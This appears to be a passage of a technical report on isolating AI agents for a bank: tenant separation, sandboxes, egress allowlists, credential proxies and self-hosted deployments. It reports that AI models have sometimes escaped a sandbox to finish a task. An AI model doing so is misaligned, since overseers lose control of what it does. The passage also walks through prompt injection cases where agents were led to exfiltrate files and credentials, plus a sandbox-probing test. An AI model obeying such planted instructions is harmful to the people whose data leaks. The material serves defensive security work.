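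The design almost guarantees this result. If the finance department's model has never received a salary record and has no way to retrieve one, no wording of the question can extract it. The test can still catch installation mistakes, such as two departments accidentally connected to the same index. It can't show that the boundary would withstand a stolen password, a timing attack or a fault in the software that keeps the instances apart.

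The study also does not report how many prompts it used. The number matters because, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. That upper limit is about 10 per cent for 30 attempts and about 1 per cent for 300, the number in Arceo and Narsing's test. A determined attacker will also try other kinds of attempt, to which the limit does not apply.

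An appendix to the study tests the surrounding infrastructure, where the separation did fail. Attackers who guessed or obtained database credentials got into a tenant's document store in 2 of 35 attempts. In a shared logging system, 2 of 20 log entries exposed material to the wrong tenant. The numbers are small and the setting was artificial, but they show why a perfect score against prompts is weak evidence that the whole system is secure.

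### Agent memory, connectors and access tokens

There is less evidence about agent memory. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025), a survey of security in MCP systems, warns that malicious material can persist across sessions and agents that share files. In the bank's case, a false note planted during client A's investigation could influence client B's.

Deleting memory after each session would limit this, if the deletion works. The "burn" part of Zhang and colleagues' design was meant to do that. In 30 trials with crashing software, files stayed on the user's device three times. In another 30, data stayed on the server four times, because of network failures, a server crash and a locked file. The program sent its deletion request only once, so a lost message left the data in place. Leftover data becomes a leak between clients if the next client's session can read it.

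Connectors have leaked in practice. Asana, which makes project-management software, opened an MCP server to its customers on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users from another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers and had gone unnoticed for up to five weeks. Gaire and colleagues recommend that every component in a shared system check a token that identifies the tenant, so that a mistake in one component isn't enough to expose a tenant's data.

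Secrets sent to a model service can also reach strangers. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted web addresses and working decoy credentials in about two million prompts to popular AI services. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders visited some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins at providers and partly to companies in model marketplaces that read customers' prompts without permission. The two million figure counts prompts sent, not secrets leaked, so it doesn't show how often leaks occur. The test supports keeping credentials out of the model's input altogether.

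### Application bugs and open storage

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other users' conversations. The fault was in how the service reused its connections to a data store, not in the model. After a cancelled request, a connection could deliver one user's data to another. OpenAI estimated that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

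*ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described another fault of this type in September 2026. The fault let an attacker take over a session, which is more serious than a user accidentally seeing a title.

A month later, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models, had left a storage area open. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the files included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider downloaded the files. An attacker can read chat logs in open storage directly, without having to guess the text token by token as in a cache attack.

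### Which boundary would have stopped each leak

Separate infrastructure here means servers and storage that no other customer uses. The table compares it with a shared service where each of the bank's clients has a separate workspace.

| Leak | Separate workspaces | Separate infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Cache signals between the bank's own clients | Stop it where the cache follows the workspace | Stops it only if each client also has its own cache |
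| Cache signals through a gateway | Stop it if the gateway uses each workspace's own key | Keeps other companies out, but the bank's clients may still share |
| Unfiltered search | Stop it if each workspace has its own index | Stops it only if each client has its own index |
| Cloudflare's cache bug | Unlikely to help | Keeps other customers' data out |
| Asana's connector bug | No help | No help while the bank uses Asana's server |
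| ChatGPT's connection bug | Unlikely to help | Keeps other customers' data out |
| 302.ai's open storage | No help | Depends on how well the bank secures its own storage |

Workspaces are effective at preventing leaks when the shared software works correctly and only needs a label showing which client a request belongs to. They protect poorly against faults in the software itself, because the same software reads and enforces the label. In those cases, the dependable protection is to have no other customers on the system.

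Separate infrastructure helps only if it includes the part that leaks. A bank could have moved its agent's entire backend in-house and still been exposed by Asana's bug, because the fault was on Asana's side of the connection. Moving the backend in-house also doesn't separate the bank's clients from each other. If the bank serves A and B from one model server with a common cache, it recreates the original timing leak on its own server. The open-source server vLLM has had a setting to guard against this since version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). The setting, cache_salt, adds a label to each request so that only requests with the same label share cached work. The bank would have to give A and B different labels.

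## Sandboxes, network limits and credential handling

A workspace determines which records a person or program may use, while a sandbox limits which files running code can open, which programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. The sandbox's limits are the same no matter who owns the records.

In the payments agent, workspace isolation can fail while the sandbox works, and the sandbox can fail while workspace isolation works. Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives client B's agent a key for client A's workspace. A's transactions then appear in B's case even if no code escapes the container and no data leaves the bank, because the sandbox doesn't check which client the data belongs to. Now suppose A's agent has the right key and receives only A's transactions. It saves them as a spreadsheet, but the reference line of one payment contains an instruction to upload that file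 to a stranger's server. If the agent follows the instruction and the sandbox allows connections to any address, the file leaves the bank, even though every access to the records followed the workspace's rules.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send network traffic. They request these operations through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the calls.

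A container has its own view of the files, running programs and network, but its system calls go to the host machine's kernel, which all containers on that machine share. A flaw in that kernel could let code in one container reach another. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies that run agents themselves, gives a hardened configuration that reduces this risk. It removes the container's administrator powers, makes its main file system read-only, cuts off its network and filters its system calls. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, and a custom one can block more.

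gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs its own kernel on virtual hardware, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. A flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and imitates devices such as disks, could still be serious. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for microVMs, leaves out unnecessary devices to reduce that risk. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

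| | Container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | The kernel | Limited use of the kernel, through gVisor | The hypervisor and the physical machine |
| Cost in speed | Low | Almost none for pure calculation; simple system calls take about twice as long; opening and closing many files can take 10 to 200 times as long | With Firecracker, a start-up time under 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of extra memory |
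| Compatibility | Runs ordinary Linux software | Software that relies on unusual system calls may fail | Runs ordinary Linux software, but the host must support virtualisation and some devices may be missing |

How much the speed matters depends on the work. At gVisor's worst rate, a step that takes two seconds in an ordinary container would take nearly seven minutes. The payments agent would hardly slow down, because it spends most of its time waiting for the model and the database.

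Strong isolation can hide an agent's activity from a bank's security team. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, reports that corporate security teams' monitoring software couldn't see inside the virtual machine where Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs code. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. No sandbox is certain to contain an agent, and Anthropic reports that its own models have sometimes escaped one to finish a task.

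### A fresh sandbox for each session

According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, every session in Claude Managed Agents gets a new container, even when several sessions use the same template. Spreadsheets, altered programs and background processes from one session therefore don't carry over to another. An attacker who takes over one session also has to start again with the next.

This protection covers only what is inside the sandbox. Memory, session history and connected code repositories all outlast it, and Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in memory loads again each time the agent starts. A fresh sandbox also doesn't help within a session, which can run for hours. If the bank handled two clients' cases in one session, both clients' files would be in the same sandbox.

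Sessions also share the template. If it installs the newest release of a software package, one compromised release can reach every later sandbox, so the bank should specify exact version numbers. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of a template, so a bank that may have to show a supervisor which software and network rules applied to a case needs its own record of each change.

### How an egress allowlist works

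An egress allowlist is a list of the only outside addresses that a sandbox may contact. It works only if code in the sandbox cannot bypass it. If a malicious instruction leads the payments agent to run code that tries to upload a file to a stranger's server, an allowlist that the code cannot bypass will block the upload.

1. The code looks up the server's name to get its numeric address. The sandbox has no direct access to the name system (DNS), so the lookup fails.

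2. The code tries a numeric address instead. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks the connection.

3. The code sends its request to the proxy, the only way out. The proxy compares the requested host with the allowlist, finds no match and refuses.

4. If the request is for a permitted host, the proxy forwards it and can log it.

The first two barriers are necessary because some programs ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. With the barriers in place, those connections fail instead of bypassing the allowlist.

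A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the host name that the program supplies, which may not be the real destination. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy where this matters. The operator of such a proxy, which in a hosted service is the supplier, can read everything that passes through it.

An allowlist can stop a leak that the model fails to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic notes that network limits would block the upload regardless of the reason for it.

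### What an allowlist lets through

An agent can leak data through any permitted destination that accepts data. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

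Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the host can do. It fixed this by adding another proxy that accepts API requests only if they carry the session's own token. It also observed that the hypervisor and gVisor had been dependable, while the proxy it had built itself failed. A bank therefore has good reason to test its own additions more than the well-known software underneath.

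Convenient settings can make the list of allowed hosts much longer than it looks. In Managed Agents, the option that lets the sandbox download software packages opens access to 36 hosts, including GitHub and GitLab, which also accept uploads from anyone with an account. Anthropic maintains this set of hosts and can change it. For confidential cases, the bank would do better to prepare the software in advance and leave the option off.

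Some of an agent's tools send data from outside the sandbox. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, for example, run on Anthropic's servers. With a hosted sandbox in limited mode, the customer's allowlist also applies to these tools. If the customer runs the sandbox, the environment's network settings don't restrict them, and their traffic doesn't pass through the customer's firewall. A web address can contain data such as an account number, so a fetch can leak data even if the agent only reads the page.

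Customers can close this gap with separate settings. Since August 2026, they have been able to restrict which sites each agent's web tools may use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* reports that Anthropic extended organisation-wide limits on web search and fetching to Managed Agents in October.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

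VentureBeat reports that in most deployments the agent holds its own access tokens, so anyone who hijacks the agent gets the tokens too. The credential proxy described earlier avoids this by keeping the real tokens in a vault and giving the agent placeholders. The bank also specifies which host may receive the key to its mail service.

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a running session uses a changed key from its next call, so a bank can replace a key without stopping work. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar arrangement for Docker's sandboxes, with a dummy value such as "proxy-managed" in place of the secret. In both cases, the proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can insert the key. Alternatively, a tool outside the sandbox can make the authenticated call itself, which avoids the decryption but requires writing a tool for each service.

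The protection depends on the list of hosts that may receive the key. In Managed Agents, a customer can let the proxy insert a key in requests to any host that the sandbox may contact. Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the key can go. If that policy is unrestricted, hijacked code could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Each key should therefore have its own short list of allowed hosts.

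A credential proxy stops an attacker from stealing the credential, but not from misusing the access it gives. If an injected instruction leads the agent to email client A's transactions to a stranger, the proxy attaches the mail key as it would for any other message. The proxy still helps considerably, because a thief can use a stolen key from anywhere, for everything it permits, until someone cancels it. An attacker who controls only the agent has to work through the proxy while the session lasts, and the proxy can log each request. To limit misuse, the bank would have to restrict the mail tool, for instance to addresses already in the client's file.

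### Pluto Security's tests of Claude Managed Agents

*Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), by the outside security company Pluto Security, examines how these controls work in a commercial service. In April 2026, the company's researchers started an agent whose allowlist contained only GitHub's API, then ran commands inside its sandbox to look for ways out.

The sandbox used gVisor, and code in it ran with full administrator rights and no system-call filter, which would be alarming in an ordinary container. Pluto considers this a deliberate choice, because the sandbox relied on gVisor to isolate the code rather than on the usual Linux restrictions.

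Every attempt the researchers made to bypass the network limits failed. Name lookups failed, direct connections to public addresses timed out, and the proxy refused hosts that were not on its list. The researchers also tried the internal address where cloud machines get information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. Requests to this address were exempt from the proxy, but a separate network filter blocked them. When the researchers copied one container's proxy token into another, the proxy rejected it.

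Pluto Security rates the credential vault as the service's strongest protection but notes that it covers only the secrets customers put in it. The agent could read anything in its environment variables, attached files and standing instructions.

Pluto also found that the service had added six hosts to the allowlist without showing them in the customer's settings, including an error-reporting service and a test version of Anthropic's API. Pluto reported no leak through these hosts, but a bank that had told its supervisor the sandbox could reach only one outside address would have been wrong. Any program in the sandbox could also read the full list of permitted hosts in the proxy token, so an attacker could learn where to try sending data.

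The strong controls were optional. An agent set up from the quickstart guide could use all eight built-in tools, including a command line, without approval and with unrestricted internet access. Most of these settings were still the defaults in late November 2026.

| Setting | Pluto's findings, April 2026 | Anthropic's documentation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Unrestricted | Unrestricted if the customer creates the environment through the API; limited if through Claude Studio |
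| Built-in tools | All on, with no approval | On, with no approval |
| MCP tools | A person approves each call | A person approves each call |
| Hosts added to the customer's list | Six | None mentioned |

The network defaults come from Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* and the approval rules from its *Permission policies*. The current documentation describes limited mode with an empty list as allowing no hosts. But Pluto found the six extra hosts in the proxy token, not in the settings, so a bank would have to inspect a live session to find out whether they are added.

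In April, Pluto found security advice scattered across several pages of Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic now explains the risks of unrestricted networking in one place and recommends limited mode unless the agent needs sites that the customer can't list in advance.

Customers can also choose an "auto" policy, under which Anthropic's server reviews each tool call and runs it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The server infers what the user wants from their messages. If the bank passed a client's email to the agent as a user message, an instruction in that email could cause the server to allow a call it would otherwise block.

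Asking a person to approve every call isn't a dependable substitute for a hard limit. Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic found that they became less attentive as the number of requests grew. Adding a sandbox that allowed routine work inside fixed limits cut the requests by 84 per cent. The bank could let its payments agent read and calculate freely within a tight sandbox and keep human approval for outgoing email, where an investigator has a better chance of noticing something wrong.

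Pluto Security also pointed out in a companion guide that a single API key gave access to every agent, session and event log in its workspace. Since August, customers have been able to create keys tied to one person or service account, which stop working when that account is no longer in the organisation. Since November, they have also been able to restrict their keys to certain network addresses. However, the older workspace keys are still available.

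Deleting a session also deletes its history. Archiving keeps the history and makes it read-only, so a bank that relies on these records as evidence should allow archiving and tightly restrict deletion.

### OpenShell and the safety of self-hosted code

Red Hat, which sells software for running company systems, argues that self-hosting an agent's sandbox determines where the code runs but not how safely it runs. Customers who run their own sandbox for Claude Managed Agents are responsible for its isolation, its network policy and the protection of credentials inside it. Pluto's good results for gVisor and the proxy therefore don't apply to a bank's own server unless the bank builds something equivalent.

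Red Hat proposes OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents in sandboxes, which NVIDIA started and Red Hat helps develop. It uses the Linux kernel features Landlock, which restricts the files a program can open, and seccomp, which filters its system calls. Each sandbox also has its own isolated network and starts with all outside connections blocked. NVIDIA says the file and process rules lock when the sandbox starts, while administrators can change the network rules during a session. This lets them block a suspicious destination immediately, but a hurried change can also allow connections to a new one.

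OpenShell's network rules can apply to individual programs inside a container, whereas an ordinary container firewall only identifies which container made a request. OpenShell identifies a program by computing a fingerprint of its file. It can also decrypt the request and check which part of a site the program is contacting. The bank could let its reporting program contact the case-notes server without allowing a general download tool to do the same. If a hijacked agent used the download tool to send data out, the fingerprint would not match and the proxy would block the request.

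A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it has been told to do. If the permitted program is an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever script it receives, a malicious script has the same access as a legitimate one. Landlock and seccomp limit what the agent's code can request from the host's kernel, but the code still runs on that kernel. OpenShell can also run sandboxes as microVMs, each with its own kernel, which would suit a bank that puts rival clients on one machine.

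OpenShell turns blocked connections into suggested rules, each with a confidence score. This saves work when a legitimate task fails, but an attack can also produce a suggestion to permit the attacker's destination, so someone who understands the case has to review each suggestion. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the default for each control and the risk of relaxing it, which gives reviewers a starting point.

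The evidence for OpenShell is still limited. Red Hat ran it with Managed Agents on a laptop and on a server cluster and showed that they work together, but did not report a break-in attempt like Pluto's. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* describes OpenShell as a Developer Preview in version 3.5 of the company's AI platform, so a bank would be adopting it early.

Red Hat also overstates what the arrangement keeps private. It says only "sanitized results" go back to Anthropic, but describes no step that removes confidential details. Without such a step, the payments agent's 200 rows would still reach Anthropic in full.

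## Self-hosting the agent's tools or its whole backend

Suppliers call an agent "self-hosted" whether the customer runs only the sandbox or everything except the model. If the customer runs only the sandbox, the supplier still stores a copy of every transaction the agent reads. If the customer runs the whole backend, the supplier may store nothing, but the backend still has to send the transactions to the model.

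The table shows who runs or holds each component. The first three arrangements follow Anthropic's Managed Agents, which comes in all three forms.

| Component | Vendor-hosted | Customer-run sandbox | Customer-run backend | Customer-run model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Supplier | Customer, or a company it hires | Customer | Customer |
| Harness | Supplier | Supplier | Customer | Customer |
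| Session history | Supplier | Supplier | Customer | Customer |
| Memory | Supplier | Supplier, with a copy in the sandbox during the session | Customer | Customer |
| Credentials | Supplier | Supplier's vault, plus any keys on the customer's own machines | Customer | Customer |
| Model | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier or a cloud provider | Customer |

The last column applies when the customer also runs the backend and uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it can download. Claude is not an open-weight model.

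### A worker inside the bank's network

Anthropic began letting customers run the sandbox in May 2026, as a public beta. Its harness then had to send commands to machines behind the customer's firewall. Anthropic solved this with a queue:

1. The bank's application creates a session for the payment case, and Anthropic places the session in a queue.

2. A worker, which is a program on the bank's own machine, checks the queue over an outbound connection and claims the session. It downloads the agent's skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and its memory stores.

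3. Claude, on Anthropic's side, requests a tool call.

4. The worker runs the call locally and posts the result back to Anthropic.

5. The harness passes the result to the model, which answers or requests another call.

Because the worker opens every connection, the bank's firewall can keep blocking all inbound traffic. If the worker is down, the session waits in the queue instead of failing. The outbound connections still carry tool inputs and outputs to Anthropic, which also keeps the memory stores. If a memory store contains a note about client A's payment habits, that note remains at Anthropic after the bank wipes its own sandbox.

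Anthropic's API rejects uploaded files and GitHub repositories attached to these sessions, so the bank has to put the case documents on the worker's machine itself. This is less convenient, but the files stay at the bank, and their contents leave only when a tool returns them. If the agent opens a contract, the text goes to Anthropic as a tool result. If it runs a script that adds up a column and prints the total, Anthropic receives only the script and the total.

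The bank can use this to reduce what it discloses. Its query tool could make the comparison itself and return a summary instead of 200 rows, reporting that the client has paid eleven new suppliers this year, none of them more than €60,000. That would answer the investigator's question about the €480,000 transfer. But the model can't detect a pattern in rows it never receives, such as a series of payments just below a reporting threshold, unless someone has written the tool to look for it.

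The worker needs a key to collect its jobs. Anthropic advises customers not to store their general API key, which they use to create sessions, on the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

### MCP tunnels

A self-hosted sandbox runs the agent's commands in an environment the customer controls. An MCP tunnel lets Anthropic's servers reach an MCP server inside the customer's network, such as one in front of the bank's transaction database. The customer installs a small gateway that makes one outbound connection, so the customer doesn't have to give the database a public address or add an inbound firewall rule.

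Anthropic describes the traffic as encrypted end to end, but its own harness is at one of the ends and can read the results.

The two mechanisms work separately or together. An agent in Anthropic's sandbox can use a tunnel to query a private database. An agent in the bank's sandbox can also use a tunnel, or the bank can avoid needing one by turning its MCP server into a custom tool that the worker runs. For the payments agent, the custom tool looks like the better choice because the bank has one less route into its network to monitor, and tunnels are still a research preview.

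### Rented sandboxes and OpenAI's equivalent

A "self-hosted" sandbox need not run on the customer's own machines. Anthropic links to guides for eleven sandbox platforms, including Amazon's, Google's and Vercel's. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a typical division of work, in which Anthropic runs the agent loop and Cloudflare supplies the sandboxes, the limits on outgoing traffic, and browser and email access. The customer deploys an open-source template to its Cloudflare account and can give each agent either a full microVM or a lighter "isolate", which starts with less of an operating system.

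Rogo, which makes AI software for institutional finance, is building an analyst agent on Managed Agents with sandboxes from Vercel. Vercel's firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network, so they never enter the sandbox. This protects the keys well, but renting a sandbox means that another company handles the data. Anthropic receives the tool results, and the sandbox provider's machines hold the working files, so a bank that rents its sandbox to reduce its dependence on one supplier has to assess both companies.

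OpenAI's Agents API has the same limitation as Anthropic's self-hosted sandbox for a bank that wants to keep transactions from its AI supplier. OpenAI's harness receives the tool results even when the customer provides the environment where the agent's commands run.

### Claude Code on the customer's machines

In a self-hosted environment for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness runs on the customer's machine. A program called a runner collects sessions from Anthropic's queue and starts a Claude Code process for each one, which itself calls the model. Anthropic still stores the transcript so that a developer can resume the session from another device.

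Running the harness in-house therefore doesn't necessarily keep the conversation history in-house, and neither does changing the model provider. A customer can send Claude Code's model requests to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, but Anthropic explains that the conversation still goes to Anthropic's servers in the session's stream of events. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep Anthropic from seeing its code would send the conversation to both Amazon and Anthropic.

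Each runner is tied to the owner of the first session it accepts, which helps keep different owners' work separate. By default, the runner shuts down when that owner's sessions finish, so the bank can restart it with an empty disk. Sessions that staff start from a shared Slack channel through Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for workplace chat, are an exception because they belong to the agent, not to the person who wrote the message. If the bank allows a runner to take several sessions, one runner can therefore serve people from different teams.

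For most enterprises, Anthropic writes, "we strongly recommend our hosted offering for operational simplicity". It reserves self-hosting for organisations whose network, tools or compliance rules require it, and tells them to assign engineers to set it up and maintain it. Self-hosted environments aren't available to organisations with a zero data retention agreement, which include some of the customers most likely to want them.

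### The whole backend, from November 2026

Companies that wanted to run the harness and keep the history themselves could already build their own service with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming kit that supplies the agent loop. But each agent is a long-running process that stores its session files on a local disk, as Anthropic notes, so the company has to design its own storage and tenant separation.

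On 12 November 2026, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers run the complete Managed Agents service. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer operates the server, its database, and the workers where the agents run their commands. All three can be in the customer's cloud account or data centre. Customers have to request access through their Anthropic account team.

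The database is PostgreSQL, an open-source system, version 16 or later. The server can run without it, but then all data is kept in memory and lost at the next restart, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026). A bank that has to show a supervisor how it closed a case would therefore need the database.

*Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Anthropic has no remote access to the self-hosted server or its logs. Staff can log in through the bank's own identity system, and the bank can keep secrets in its own secret manager. In the hosted service, an administrator at the supplier could open the vault, and the credential proxy could not prevent this. Self-hosting moves that access to the bank's own administrators.

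The proxy still keeps keys out of the sandbox, but only for MCP tools and "supported API calls", according to *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bank should check whether the proxy covers any other service the agent uses before the agent starts work.

According to Cornelißen, the self-hosted version lacks the hosted version's scheduled runs, file uploads through Anthropic's Files API, and ready-made skills for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. Customers can't transfer existing agents and sessions to it, so they have to recreate them. Anthropic had published no price for the server software when the beta opened.

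For a bank with rival clients, the most important difference is how the clients are kept separate. According to Cornelißen, self-hosting customers need a separate installation for each tenant or level of trust. In the hosted service, the bank could give clients A and B a workspace each. In its own data centre, it would need to give each of them a server, a database and a set of workers. The bank therefore can't simply add workspace isolation to self-hosting. Separate installations isolate clients more strongly than workspace labels do, but they are also much more work. A bank with several thousand corporate clients could hardly maintain one for each, and would probably reserve them for clients whose interests conflict most.

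### Identifiers and a substitute model

*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) examines details in Anthropic's documentation that the announcement leaves out. When the server uses Anthropic's own API, it sends identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment with every model call. It doesn't send them to other providers. The identifiers contain no names or case data, though each encodes the time the server created it. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, and customers can't turn them off. Cornelißen describes the documentation the same way.

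The identifiers add little to what Anthropic can see during a call, since the prompt already contains the case. They matter more afterwards, because zero data retention covers prompts and responses but not identifiers. Anthropic could therefore keep a record of how many calls each session made and when. If the bank had one environment per client, that record would show how active each unnamed client's cases were. This is a small disclosure for most banks, but a description of what leaves the network should include it.

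The other detail affects the quality of the evidence. If one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, another Claude model, chosen by Anthropic and possibly less capable, may answer instead. Vonk reports that there is no alert when this happens, although the session history shows the switch. This matters more to a financial crime team than to most, because a file about fraud or hacking might trigger a classifier. Even if the bank has tested one model for these investigations and told its supervisor so, a different model could write part of a case assessment without the investigator knowing.

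The bank can prevent this by setting `inference.model_fallback` to false. That seems the better default for regulated work, because a declined request then fails visibly and a person can take over the case.

Vonk read the documentation but did not run the beta, so this account of what the server sends depends on Anthropic's description. Customers control the network, so they can check that description by recording the server's outgoing connections.

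### Which company receives the model requests

In the self-hosted backend, the customer can send requests to Claude through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry, or its own gateway in front of one of them. Unlike in Claude Code, choosing Bedrock here takes Anthropic's servers out of the path, because the harness no longer reports the session to Anthropic.

The name of a cloud product doesn't reliably show who handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS. Google sells one version of Claude that it manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the processor differs accordingly. A bank that trusts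 its cloud provider with confidential records should therefore check which version it is buying before it treats Claude as part of the same arrangement.

A bank that runs its own gateway can inspect every request in one place, remove names or account numbers, and block anything that should not leave. But if the gateway sends every client's requests under one key, it also introduces the cache problem described earlier.

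### Zero data retention for agents

Like the hosted service, self-hosted sandboxes don't qualify for zero data retention, because Anthropic stores their transcripts too. If the customer hosts the whole backend, it stores the transcripts itself, and the calls to Claude become ordinary API requests. If the customer has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, it covers those requests. For a bank, this may be the strongest reason to choose the new, fully self-hosted version.

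The agreement has several exceptions:

- **The most capable models.** Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it retain and review inputs and outputs from these models, and this clause overrides a zero data retention agreement.

- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, and longer or otherwise where the law requires it. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, according to Anthropic.

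- **Some features.** Anthropic keeps batches of requests for 29 days and data from its code execution tool for up to 30. MCP tunnels also fall outside the agreement. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a developer could add one without noticing that the data is no longer covered.

- **Other organisations.** Anthropic enables zero data retention for one organisation at a time. A bank that gives rival clients separate organisations has to request it for each.

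Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule with Fable 5, citing evidence of attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September 2026 that some cases involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Keeping data makes it easier for a supplier to recognise an attack spread over many requests, but under the rule customers with confidential records must either accept a stored copy or use a weaker model.

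Anthropic addresses this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the retained safety data in storage that the customer controls. Eligible organisations can then use the Covered Models without Anthropic storing their prompts. The documentation ties the exception for self-hosted Managed Agents to the older zero data retention arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR. The new arrangement ought to cover these agents too, because the self-hosted server sends ordinary API requests, but a bank should get written confirmation.

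An organisation with a Legacy ZDR agreement can also allow 30-day retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. The bank could run less sensitive cases on a Covered Model in that workspace and the rest on an older model. This is a good use of workspaces because the provider enforces the setting and rejects requests to Covered Models from workspaces without retention.

Choosing Bedrock or Google doesn't avoid the 30-day rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. But the terms still allow Anthropic to process data about the use of Covered Models there, under its data processing agreement. A bank that chose Bedrock to exclude Anthropic would need to read that clause closely.

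Even without exceptions, zero data retention is a promise about storage. If the provider honors it, there are no stored prompts for a later break-in or court order to expose, but the customer has no technical way to check that the provider deleted them.

### The reported eight-hour duty and the beta's terms

A day after the launch, the technology news site The New Stack reported in a headline that self-hosting customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. Owen (2026) points out in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* that the headline doesn't define a safety risk or give the penalty for missing the deadline. It also leaves unclear whether "act" means installing an update, disabling a feature or stopping every agent.

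Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, in the version from just before the launch, contain no such duty. The report remains unconfirmed, since a later version or a separate agreement for the private beta could include one. The bank should ask before it signs. If the duty exists, someone has to be able to receive a notice and stop the agents at any hour, because eight hours can pass overnight before staff return to work.

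All versions of Managed Agents are still in beta. Under its published terms, Anthropic provides beta services "as-is", warns that they may not suit production use, and owes no indemnity for them. Its liability is limited to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. If a fault in the server exposed client A's transactions to client B, the bank could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic, unless it had negotiated different terms.

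### One database query in each arrangement

The payments agent from the earlier example requests one client's transactions, receives 200 rows and assesses a transfer of €480,000. Suppose it also makes a spreadsheet of the results. The table lists what leaves the bank during this work, which doesn't include the database or its password.

| Arrangement | What leaves the bank | What an outside company stores |
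|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | Instructions, tool definitions, the question and the 200 rows | Anthropic: all of these, plus the query, the answer, the spreadsheet, memory and any keys in its vault |
| Customer-run sandbox | The same, plus the text of any file the agent reads and the output of its commands | Anthropic: the session history, memory and any keys in its vault. The spreadsheet stays at the bank unless the agent reads it back |
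| Customer-run sandbox, rented | The same as above, plus the working files | Anthropic: the same as above. The sandbox provider: the spreadsheet, for as long as the sandbox keeps it |
| Customer-run backend with Anthropic's API | The full conversation in each model request, including the 200 rows, plus three identifiers | Anthropic: no prompts or answers under zero data retention, apart from the exceptions |
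| Customer-run backend with Bedrock | The full conversation in each model request, including the 200 rows | Amazon: whatever its terms allow |
| Customer-run model | Nothing for this query | Nothing |

If the agent then emails the client, the message leaves the bank in every arrangement, including the last.

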